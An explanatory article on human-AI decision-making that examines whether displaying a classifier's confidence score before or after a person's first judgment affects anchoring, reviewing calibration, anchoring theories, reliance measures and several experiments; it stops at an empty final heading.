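# Showing a model's confidence before or after a person's first judgment: effects on anchoring

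## Confidence scores, anchoring and the order of judgment

A doctor in an emergency department opens an X-ray of a wrist, and a computer program displays "fracture, 87%" beside the image. "Fracture" is the program's recommendation, and "87%" is its confidence score, an estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right. Many decision aids work this way, and their designers must decide when to show the output. The program can display it with the image or withhold it until the doctor has studied the image and recorded her own answer.

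The order could matter because of anchoring, in which a value seen early pulls a person's final judgment towards it more than the information in that value warrants. A doctor who sees 87% first may read a doubtful shadow as a break. If she makes her own judgment first, the number may influence her less, but it may also help her less when the program is right and she is wrong. Showing the number later could therefore weaken anchoring without leading to better decisions.

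### Where the number comes from

The program in the example is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A typical neural-network classifier ends by computing one raw number per category, say 1.9 for "fracture" and 0 for "no fracture". A standard formula, the softmax function, then converts these numbers into shares that sum to one by raising the constant *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. Since *e* to the power of 1.9 is about 6.69 and *e* to the power of 0 is 1, the share for "fracture" is 6.69 / 7.69, or 0.87. A designer can show that share as a percentage, a word such as "high" or a coloured bar, and all of these count as confidence scores.

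The formula does not guarantee that 0.87 is the probability that the wrist is fractured. Training adjusts the network to give the correct category a large share on examples with known answers. Once the network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, making the raw numbers larger reduces its training error further. Doubling the raw numbers in the wrist example leaves "fracture" ahead but raises its score from 87% to 98% without any new information about the wrist.

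A change of setting can also make the scores inaccurate. Suppose that the scores match the true frequencies at a clinic where half the X-rays show a fracture, and that a hospital then adopts the program for patients of whom one in ten has a fracture. At the clinic, a score of 87% means the odds of a fracture are 6.69 to 1. If fractured wrists look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones, then by Bayes' rule the odds at the hospital are 0.74 to 1, a chance of about 43%, although the screen still shows 87%.

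How useful a confidence score is to the person reading it depends on calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that it is right in about 80% of the cases it scores at 80%. Discrimination is how well the scores separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model reads thousands of X-rays and gets eight out of every ten right.

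| Scores on the ten cases | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every case | Exact | None: right and wrong answers have the same score |
| 95% on the eight right answers, 90% on the two wrong ones | Poor: no answer with a score of 90% is right | Perfect: every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one |
| 100% on five right answers, 60% on the other five, of which three are right | Exact at both values | Partial |

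A common way to measure discrimination is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer has the higher score. The last row of the table gives 16 pairs. The right answer scores higher in ten of them and ties in six. Counting each tie as half gives 13/16, or 0.81, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

If the score is 80% on every case, the doctor knows how often to expect an error but not in which cases. With scores of 95% and 90%, she could catch both errors, but only if she had learned that 90% is a warning, and most people would take it as reassurance. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024), a review of research on people who decide with a model's help, describes confidence measures as an aid to working out when the model may be wrong. They help with this only to the extent that the score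 discriminates between right and wrong answers. Nobody can therefore say how far the doctor should move towards "fracture, 87%", and so how much of her movement is anchoring, without knowing something about both the score's calibration and its discrimination.

### The anchoring effect and its two accounts

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

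Later research leaves little doubt that anchoring is real. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after corrections for publication bias. But the results vary widely, and sampling error doesn't explain about 94% of that variation, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect of any particular screen. The effect also seems to shrink or vanish when people see a number but aren't asked to compare anything with it. A confidence score in the corner of a display, which a busy doctor barely considers, may be closer to that situation than to an experiment that asks for a comparison.

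The X-ray differs from the wheel of fortune in two other ways. A confidence score usually carries some information, so some movement towards it is correct, whereas any movement towards the wheel's number is a mistake because the wheel carries no information about the United Nations. The doctor is also choosing between "no" and "yes" rather than estimating a percentage, so a score changes her answer only if it shifts how likely she thinks a fracture is by enough to move her from one answer to the other. The 1974 result is a reason to suspect that people anchor on confidence scores, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

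Psychologists have offered two main accounts of why anchoring happens. One is insufficient adjustment, proposed by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, concluded that people stop once they reach a plausible value. Suppose the doctor, on her own, would find any chance of fracture between 50% and 75% plausible. Starting from 87%, she moves down to 75% and stops there because it is plausible. Without the score, she might have settled near the middle of her range.

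The other account is selective accessibility, or selective retrieval of supporting evidence. Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016) argue in *Anchoring* that considering an anchor brings compatible information to mind more readily, and that people then base their judgment on this one-sided information. In the X-ray case, the doctor treats "fracture" as a hypothesis and checks it. She looks for a dark line, finds something faint that could be one, and gives less weight to the smooth outline of the bone around it. On this account, the score changes what she notices, rather than only her starting point as in the adjustment account.

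Recent evidence leans towards adjustment over selective accessibility. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered preprint with 1,968 participants, varied many conditions within one design. Its results fitted adjustment, and an account based on noise in people's estimates, better than selective accessibility. Mental load and more extreme anchors made the effect larger, and debiasing made it smaller. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, which suggests that a short pause after seeing a number does little to reduce its influence. However, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* (2026) argues for a mixture of the two, and cites earlier work suggesting that adjustment matters more when people produce their own anchors.

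Both accounts predict that a model's score will influence a person's final judgment less if it appears after their first judgment. If anchoring is insufficient adjustment, a doctor who has already put the chance of fracture at 60% starts from her own figure. When the model's 87% appears, she adjusts upward but stops early, so she stays near 60%. If anchoring is selective retrieval, the score influences her less because she examined the bone before anyone suggested a fracture, and she can still recall the signs she noticed against one.

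The adjustment and selective retrieval accounts make different predictions about a hurried first answer. The adjustment account predicts that even a careless "no fracture" will weaken the score's influence, because a quick guess is enough to move the starting point. Selective retrieval predicts little benefit from such a guess, because the doctor has gathered hardly any evidence of her own. It also allows that seeing the score later may help, since a score that prompts her to re-examine the image with a new hypothesis may lead her to a break she had missed.

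Under either account, a person's first judgment can itself be anchored, because people can anchor on starting points they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman showed this by giving high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same factors in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few factors and adjusted upward from the result, and the descending order gave a higher starting point.

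Another experiment in the same article measured people's confidence in two ways. One group considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and for each one named a value they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of exceeding the true value. A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds that each one exceeded the true value. Unbiased answers would have been odds of 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events they had in effect given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the first group started from their own best estimates and adjusted too little, while the second started from even odds or from the value in the question. People's calibration therefore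 depends on how they are asked, and a designer who asks a doctor for a first judgment removes one anchor but introduces another.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists study advice-taking with an experimental setup called the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. One participant, the judge, is responsible for the decision, and the advisor has no vote. In the usual form, the judge records an initial answer to a question, such as the distance between two cities, then receives the advisor's answer and gives a final one. Researchers base their usual measures of advice-taking on the difference between the judge's initial and final answers.

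Research on AI advice adopted both the design and the theory of research on human advice, with a model as the advisor. Steyvers and Kumar equate the "sequential" arrangement in AI studies, in which the model's advice appears only after an independent decision, with the judge-advisor system. For *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) screened 755 articles, reviewed 120 and organised them by topics from the literature on human advisors, which Dalal had helped to review in 2006. They found that much of that literature also applies to AI. People make more use of advice from a source they regard as expert, whether human or machine. But they tend to hold past mistakes more heavily against an AI advisor than against a human one.

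The comparison with numerical advice fits less well when a model gives a category and a confidence score. An advisor's estimate of a distance is on the same scale as the judge's own, so the judge can move a third of the way towards it. A doctor who has answered "no fracture" and then sees "Fracture, 87%" either changes her answer or keeps it, though her certainty may shift. Steyvers and Kumar also caution that many AI experiments use simulated models with accuracy fixed in advance, which lack real models' tendency to go wrong on some of the same cases as people. Many also use low-stakes problems that take little expertise, and it is unclear how far their results extend to a hospital.

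In a one-step display, the person sees the case and the model's output together and answers once. In a two-step display, the person records a first judgment, then sees the output and may revise. Steyvers and Kumar call these concurrent and sequential presentation. A program that shows its output after a pause, or only when the user asks for it, is not a two-step display, because it leaves time for a first judgment but does not require the user to record one.

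### Why judge first, and what to hold back

Designers who favour the two-step display mostly reason from the anchoring literature. In a column for interface designers, *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, Yocco (2026) recommends asking for the user's assessment before showing the model's, because the user's own estimate then serves as a competing anchor. In his example, a user who has committed to a price of $120 resists a suggested $150 better than one who sees the $150 first. He thinks this matters most when a human reviewer is meant to catch the model's errors, because anchoring draws the reviewer towards the answers that need checking. The column is a practitioner's argument and reports no test of the display.

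Steyvers and Kumar give a different reason to have people judge first. Doing so may encourage people to reflect independently and so recall more relevant information. That benefit could appear even if the score had no anchoring effect, and it would probably depend on people taking the first judgment seriously. The experiments on timing that they review give conflicting results on whether accuracy improves.

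Yocco acknowledges that the recommended two-step display has drawbacks. The extra step takes time, and in routine work with a reliable model, the model's influence may be welcome. If the right price is $150, a user who would have guessed $120 but settles on $140 because of the model has made a better decision. Anchoring harms decisions when the model is wrong, or when it leads a person to discount something she knows that the model didn't take into account. Designers considering the two-step display have to weigh these cases against those in which a person sticks to a wrong first judgment despite seeing the correct answer.

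"Showing the AI later" can also mean holding back both the recommendation and the confidence score, or only the score. In the first case, the doctor records her answer from the image alone and then sees "fracture, 87%". In the second, she sees "fracture" from the start and records her answer before seeing the 87%. She already has a hypothesis to confirm, so her answer is not strictly a first judgment.

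A program may also show the score first and hold back the recommendation. This works only if the screen doesn't name the answer that the score refers to. "Probability of fracture: 87%" gives the recommendation away, so the display would have to say something like "The model is 87% confident." A low score could prompt the doctor to look harder. If a study compares a one-step display with a two-step display that delays both the recommendation and the score, a difference in the final answers could come from the timing of either.

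## How to tell anchoring from justified reliance

A doctor's agreement with the model doesn't prove anchoring, because a confidence score usually carries some information. To show anchoring, a researcher has to compare how far the score moved the doctor's judgment with how far it should have moved it, which is harder to determine.

### Measures of reliance

Suppose a doctor looks at a wrist X-ray and puts the chance of a fracture at 40%. She then sees a model's estimate of 80% and changes hers to 60%. Her weight of advice is the distance she moved divided by the distance between her first estimate and the model's, which is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean she kept her first estimate, and a value of 1 would mean she adopted the model's.

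If she can answer only "fracture" or "no fracture", she can't move halfway, so researchers use the switch rate. A doctor who initially disagrees with the recommendation on 20 wrists and switches to it on 8 of them has a switch rate of 40%. Unlike over-reliance and under-reliance, neither measure depends on who was right.

| Measure | Formula | Needs a recorded first judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | (final − first) / (advice − first) | Yes |
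| Switch rate | Disagreements in which the person adopts the recommendation / all disagreements between first judgment and recommendation | Yes |
| Over-reliance | Wrong recommendations the person follows / all wrong recommendations | No |
| Under-reliance | Right recommendations the person rejects / all right recommendations | No |

Weight of advice and switch rate can't be computed in a one-step display because it doesn't record a first judgment. A doctor who sees "fracture" and answers "fracture" may have changed her mind or may have thought so all along. This limit has shaped the research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty used a display with a first judgment and four used a one-step display, with some studies using both.

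The formula for over-reliance can also differ between papers. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of correct first judgments that people abandon for a wrong answer, divided by the number of initial disagreements with the model. This formula requires a first judgment and excludes cases in which the person and the model independently made the same mistake. Nine of the studies they reviewed used two measures from 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgments that people correct when the model is right, and relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgments that they keep when the model is wrong.

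Asking for a first judgment turns a one-step display into a two-step one, so a researcher studying the one-step display can instead use a comparison group of doctors who judge the same X-rays without the model. If their estimates average 40% and those of the doctors who see the score average 60%, the score raised the average by 20 percentage points. The researcher can't tell from these averages which doctors' estimates the score changed, or whether it raised some and lowered others.

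Over-reliance and under-reliance also need to be reported together, because a screen that makes people follow the model less will usually reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often examine them separately. Even a combined measure can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to a model's advice made participants follow it more, and raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no evidence that the explanations' effect on following the advice depended on whether the advice was right, so the rise in appropriate reliance doesn't show that participants became better at judging it. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could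 easily be chance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose that a doctor and a model disagree on 100 wrists, that the model is right on 70 of them, and that nothing on the screen or in the image shows which 70. She follows the model on 70 wrists, in effect at random. She will then follow it on about 21 of the 30 wrists where it is wrong, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and reject it on about 21 of the 70 where it is right, an under-reliance rate of 30%. She gets 58 wrists right but would have got 70 right by following the model every time, so she follows it too little, although the two rates suggest that she follows it too much.

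Guo and colleagues instead compare how often a person follows the model when the two disagree with how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would. They separate errors caused by following the model too often or too seldom from errors caused by failing to tell when it is right. If the doctor had no way to tell the cases apart, she should have followed the model every time. She followed it only 70% of the time, and this under-reliance caused all of her 12 extra errors. If a careful look would have shown her exactly which 70 recommendations were right, she followed the model the right number of times but not always on the right wrists, and all 42 of her errors came from failing to tell the cases apart. Holding back a score might correct how often she follows the model without helping her recognize when it is right.

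### How far the doctor should have moved

The doctor who went from 40% to 60% moved half of the way to the model's 80%. Whether that was the right amount depends on the evidence behind the two numbers. Suppose that she and the model are both calibrated, that half of such wrists are fractured, and that their evidence is independent, meaning that among fractured wrists, and separately among healthy ones, what she notices is unrelated to what the model detects. Bayes' rule then lets us multiply their odds. Her 40% is odds of 2 to 3, the model's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the product is 8 to 3, a chance of about 73%. She therefore moved too little, since reaching 73% would have taken a weight of advice of 0.82 rather than 0.5.

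The base rate matters because each estimate already includes it. The general formula divides by the base odds so as not to count them twice:

combined odds = (person's odds × model's odds) / base odds

If only one in ten such wrists is fractured, the base odds are 1 to 9 and the combined odds are 24 to 1, or 96%. At that base rate, the doctor's 40% is evidence of a fracture, since it is four times the usual chance.

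Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, since the doctor and the program both use the same picture. Suppose both relied on the same faint dark line, which favours a fracture by 2 to 1. Her odds and the model's both include this evidence, so multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing the product by 2 corrects for this and gives odds of 4 to 3, or 57%. Her final answer of 60% is now slightly too high.

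| Strength of the evidence they share | Benchmark | The doctor's 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | Too low |
| 1.5 to 1 for a fracture | 64% | A little too low |
| 2 to 1 for a fracture | 57% | A little too high |
| 4 to 1 for a fracture, which is everything the model has | 40% | Too high: she had nothing to learn from the score |

If the shared evidence had pointed away from a fracture, removing the repetition would have raised the benchmark instead. The same weight of advice, 0.5, can mean too little movement or too much, and readers can't tell which from that number alone.

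In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated a benchmark that doesn't assume a radiologist's information and a model's prediction are independent. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without the model's numerical probabilities, and took the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer. They used the assessments made without the model's output to estimate how likely a disease was for each combination of the radiologist's information and the model's prediction, so the estimates already reflect any overlap between the two.

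In the best-fitting model of their behaviour, the radiologists gave the AI prediction too little weight relative to their own information and wrongly treated the two as independent. Agarwal and colleagues show that someone who only under-weights the prediction still gains from seeing it, though less than she could. Treating the two as independent means counting shared evidence twice, which can leave someone worse off with the prediction than without it. In the experiment, the radiologists' assessments improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

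### Experiments that can isolate anchoring

Estimating such a benchmark takes a lot of data. Some experimental designs help isolate anchoring with less data, but in each of them a justified response to the score could still explain the result.

A researcher can show the same X-ray to two randomly chosen groups of doctors, giving one group a model score of 60% and the other a score of 87%. Any difference between the groups' final judgments then comes from the score, but some difference is justified. For a doctor who would say 40% on her own, and whose evidence is independent of the model's, a simple benchmark for the final judgment is 50% after the lower score and 82% after the higher one, so only a gap of more than 32 points would be a sign of anchoring.

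Invented scores also aren't calibrated, and doctors who notice this will rightly start to discount them. A researcher could avoid the problem by taking two calibrated models that disagree about some X-rays and randomising which model's score appears.

An even cleaner test uses a number that participants know carries no information, as with the wheel of fortune. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments of this kind on numerical estimates. Participants moved their estimates towards advice they had been told was useless, and the shift remained after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of the advice. The effect didn't depend on how good the advice was. The experiments tested recommended estimates rather than confidence scores, but justified reliance can't explain the result.

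Another design gives people the same information in different orders. A doctor who weighs the image and the score correctly should reach the same answer whichever she sees first. If final judgments on the same cases and scores differ between a one-step and a two-step display, the order affected them. The test compares only final judgments, so it doesn't need a first judgment from the one-step display.

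Comparing people who see the score before their first judgment with people who see it afterward has two weaknesses. Doctors who must record an answer before seeing the score may study the image for longer and so learn more from it, though equal viewing times would partly prevent this. A difference between the groups also doesn't show whether people relied too much on the early score or stuck too closely to their own first judgment. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, reports an experiment on anchoring in general, in which 312 people received an anchor either before or after the relevant facts. The measure was the estimate's distance from the anchor divided by the true value's distance from the anchor. It averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last, so the early anchor had a stronger effect. The size of the difference is less certain than its direction, because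 the preprint reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, while its averages and their spread imply about 0.8.

A researcher who can't run an experiment may still be able to use a threshold in the display. Suppose a coloured box turns from yellow to red when the model's fracture score reaches 80%. Wrists with scores of 79% and 81% are nearly alike, so doctors should diagnose fractures in nearly the same share of each. A jump in diagnoses at 80% would mean the colour influenced the doctors. Fogliato and colleagues looked for such a jump in a 2022 radiology study.

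The jump is a mistake if the doctors could see the exact score beside the colour, because the colour then added no information. But if they saw only the colour, and red cases average 90% while yellow ones average 70%, they are right to treat a wrist with a hidden score of 81% like any other red case.

### Disagreement under time pressure

Other studies infer anchoring from how closely people's final answers follow the model's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), for example, regresses experts' final pathology estimates on the model's advice and their own first estimates, and treats the weight on the advice as anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which people agree with the model.

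They began with a version of the odds formula in which each source of evidence has an exponent:

final odds = (odds from the case)^α × (odds from the model)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A rational person has exponents of 1. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as a β above 1, which gives the model's output more weight than its evidence justifies. If the doctor who settled on 60% gave her own evidence full weight, her β was about 0.58, which is the opposite of anchoring. A larger β makes agreement with the model more likely, so Rastogi and colleagues concluded that agreement can be used to measure anchoring, as long as people have some reason to disagree.

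In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. They practised on 15 students. After each answer, they saw the correct answer and the model's prediction. To induce anchoring, the researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match. The model's actual accuracy on new students was 66.5%.

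The participants then judged 36 students in a one-step display that showed the model's recommendation without a confidence score. For eight of these students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction that the model had made with moderate confidence (60% to 80%). Each participant completed blocks with 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student, in random order. If anchoring comes from stopping an adjustment too soon, people should disagree with the model more often when they have more time, provided they know enough to see the error.

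People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the unaltered predictions close to 10% of the time at every time limit. Rastogi and colleagues took this as confirmation that more time reduces anchoring. The estimated effect, one percentage point more disagreement per extra second, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

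A second experiment, with 479 participants, added a group who never saw the model's output. The researchers also trained the model without three of the facts that participants could see, so that people could contribute information it lacked, and its accuracy fell to 60%. Participants again practised with a model described as 85% accurate. Two groups had more time for students when the model's confidence was low, and one of these groups also saw the confidence labelled "low" or "high".

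| Model output shown | Seconds per student | Accuracy, all students | Accuracy where the model was wrong and its confidence low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Recommendation | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Recommendation | 10 or 25, at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Recommendation | 25 if confidence was low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Recommendation and verbal score | 25 if confidence was low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

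The recommendation clearly changed people's answers. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, people given 25 seconds were right in 61.8% of cases if they saw no recommendation and 37.5% if they saw one. Adding the verbal score recovered about a quarter of that loss, but no group saw the score with a fixed time limit, so the experiment can't separate the score's effect from that of the change in timing. Across all students, the groups' accuracy hardly differed.

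### Collins's objection

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Jason Collins (2025) disputes that these results show anchoring. He points out that the first experiment lets us observe only whether participants disagreed with the model. A participant may start from the recommendation and adjust too little, which would be anchoring, or she may defer to it unless she finds a clear reason not to. Deferring is reasonable for someone who was told that the model is 85% accurate and saw that figure confirmed in practice. Following such a model will reduce accuracy where the model is wrong and raise it where the model is right, and Collins notes that both happened in the second experiment.

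In the first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the model was 85% accurate, but its accuracy on its training data was 70.8%. If a model is equally accurate on passes and fails, its recommendation is worth odds of 5.67 to 1 at 85% accuracy and 2.42 to 1 at 70.8%. In the paper's formula, β is the exponent a person applies to those odds, and a β of 1 gives the recommendation its proper weight. Because 2.42 squared is about 5.9, a person who believes the 85% figure and has a β of 1 will agree with the model about as often as a person who knows the true accuracy and has a β of 2. Researchers therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether participants were biased or believed the false figure they were given.

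The reversed predictions make the case stronger. The full model had given the correct answer for those eight students a probability of at most 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The stated accuracy implied higher odds, 5.67 to 1, that the recommendation was right. A participant who read the facts as well as the model did, accepted the stated accuracy and treated the recommendation as independent evidence should therefore have followed the wrong recommendation every time. By that standard, the 67% who disagreed at 25 seconds relied on the model too little. The calculation is rough, because participants may have guessed that the model did worse on harder cases, and they saw the same facts as the model, but it is enough to show that following the recommendation was not a sign of irrationality.

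The effect of time doesn't distinguish anchoring from justified reliance either. With only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong prediction is right, so the experiment showed only that accuracy on eight hard cases rose when people had longer to think. It might have risen just as much with no recommendation on the screen. Checking this would have required a group that judged the same students unaided at both 10 and 25 seconds. The first experiment had no such group, and the unaided group in the second always had 25 seconds.

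Collins shows that these experiments fail to establish that people anchor on advice, but it would go too far to conclude from his argument that people don't. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues, participants moved towards numbers they had been told were worthless, which deference can't explain.

He argues more broadly that people usually move too little towards a model. He cites a 2018 experiment in which participants' changes to a model's forecasts often increased the error, and a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The radiologists who under-weighted the model's probabilities are another example. But this pattern is an average, and those same radiologists treated shared evidence as independent, which can move a judgment too far in particular cases. A designer may therefore find that people rely on the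 model too little overall but too much when it is wrong.

Showing some participants the recommendation before their first judgment and others after it would separate the two explanations in the student task. If participants knew the model's true accuracy and had equal time with the facts, deference would lead both groups to the same final answers. Anchoring on the recommendation would produce more agreement with the reversed predictions in the group that saw it before judging. Rastogi and colleagues always showed the recommendation from the start, so we can't tell from their data which would have happened.

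## Whether to show a confidence score

The simplest way to test whether a confidence score helps is to give two groups the same recommendations at the same point in the task and show the score to only one of them. People usually respond to the score, but whether their decisions improve depends largely on whether it tells them something they could not have worked out themselves.

### Reliance and accuracy

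In an early experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Every participant recorded a first judgment, and some then saw the model's confidence score, worded as "correct N times out of 10". People switched to the model's answer more often when its score was high, but final accuracy did not rise. Zhang and colleagues call this switching pattern trust calibration, meaning that people's trust in the model rises and falls with its reliability from case to case.

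Their explanation is that the people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose a program reports 60% confidence on each of 100 wrist images and is right on 60 of them. A doctor who sees the low score and relies on her own judgment does better only if she gets more than 60 right. If she and the program both misread the same blurred images, she too will get about 60 right. The experiment was also small, with 72 participants divided among several groups, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

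Later work did find a gain with a one-step display. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, and learned the correct answer after each case. The model was right on 80% of the cases, and the groups differed in what they saw of its output.

| Model output shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Recommendation | 79.0% |
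| Recommendation, and a statement that the model is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and a numerical score for each case | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

People who saw the score with the recommendation were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the recommendation alone, which is between one and two more correct answers out of 40. The researchers tested each group against one without a model, which they recruited separately. Comparing the score group with the recommendation-only group is fairer because participants were randomly assigned between the two. By a rough calculation from the paper's standard errors, the difference is only just statistically significant.

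The source of the gain is clearer than its size. In Behzad and colleagues' study, the gain came from the model's right answers, because showing the score doubled the odds that people followed them. The cases were chosen so that half of the model's mistakes carried a high score and half a low one. For a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right, the study's regressions imply that adding the score raised the chance of following a high-score mistake from about 85% to 94% and lowered the chance of following a low-score mistake from about 61% to 49%. These two effects largely cancelled out, so an over-reliance rate covering all the mistakes would have shown almost no change.

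Telling people only that the model was 80% accurate raised the odds that they followed it by about a third, but gave them no way to tell which of its answers to follow.

Nobody knows which difference between the two experiments explains why accuracy rose in only one of them. Participants in the 2025 experiment had no first judgment to defend, but they also got feedback after every answer, which may have taught them how reliable the scores were.

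### Weak and strong models

The quality of the model matters too. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 people sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 object categories. Everyone recorded a first judgment and then saw advice from one of three image classifiers, whose accuracy was well below, close to or above that of humans. Some people in each classifier's group saw only its top answer, highlighted in a fixed shade of green. The rest saw its confidence in all 16 categories, with darker greens for the answers it rated more likely.

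Displaying confidence lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23% with the weakest classifier, raised them by 14% with the strongest, and made no clear difference with the middle one. The effects on accuracy are smaller than these changes in odds. If people would be right 70% of the time without the score, their accuracy would fall to 64% with the weakest classifier and rise to 73% with the strongest.

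People's willingness to change their answers went in the opposite direction from accuracy. Showing confidence raised the odds that participants changed their first judgment by 56% with the weakest classifier and lowered them by 30% with the strongest. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that users of the strong classifier kept their own answers when they saw that it was unsure. The weak classifier had not been trained on distorted images and had the worst calibration of the three, so its dark green squares may have misled people. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of a model's accuracy from that of its calibration.

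Besides confidence, the coloured display showed alternative answers that the plain display hid. Suppose a participant answers "dog" and the classifier's top answer is also "dog". The plain display would confirm her answer, but the coloured one may also show "bear" in a shade nearly as dark, and she may switch to it. The study counted any change of answer as a switch, so some of the additional switching with the weak classifier may have been towards these alternatives. A cleaner test would show only the top answer, with a single shade or number beside it.

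The results also call for caution because each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 participants. The regressions compare the groups' final answers and adjust for how distorted the images were, but not for how well each group did on its first judgments. If one group happened to be better at recognizing objects, its advantage would look like an effect of the display. The reversal between weak and strong models is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

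### Confident mistakes

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, examined misleading scores more closely. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of such puzzles on their own. After recording a first judgment, each participant saw a simulated model's answer with a verbal score describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers scripted the model to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles.

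On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, it showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and on the remaining five it showed moderate confidence. Between the first and final judgments, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the first group and by 2 points on the second.

The two sets of puzzles that Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated and miscalibrated differed in discrimination. In the first set, the labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and in the second they did so perfectly in the wrong direction. Calibration is a property of many cases taken together, and a label such as "highly confident" gives no frequency to compare with the results. Even an exactly calibrated model produces cases of both kinds, since one in five of its answers with a score of 80% is wrong,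 and a designer cannot show only the cases in which the score matches the result. The 18-point gap therefore measures how strongly people respond to the label, and it overstates what they would gain from a better calibrated program.

The paper reports the odds that people ended with a wrong answer in two situations. As percentages, they are roughly as follows.

| Model's label | Gave up a right first judgment when the model was wrong | Corrected a wrong first judgment when the model was right |
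|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 32% | 65% |
| Moderate confidence | 7% | 41% |
| Low confidence | 12% | 14% |

People who had solved a puzzle still abandoned their answer in about a third of the cases where the model confidently contradicted them. Recording a first judgment therefore does not always prevent a confident wrong answer from influencing people. It may reduce that influence, but we can't tell from this experiment because everyone made a first judgment before seeing the model's answer. The experiment also had no group that saw recommendations without confidence labels, so we don't know whether the labels did more good than harm overall.

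Low confidence also did harm. When the model was right but only slightly confident, people corrected just 14% of their wrong answers. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed that the labels were unreliable on some puzzles. A simpler explanation is that people followed the model when it was highly confident and ignored it when it was not, which would explain both columns of the table. Accepting a confident system's answer is also defensible for someone who can solve only a quarter of the puzzles and does not know how often the system is right.

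The figures for the three labels are not strictly comparable. All participants saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so a hard puzzle could make its label look more or less persuasive than it was. This may be why people abandoned correct answers slightly more often when the label was low than when it was moderate.

### Improving calibration alone

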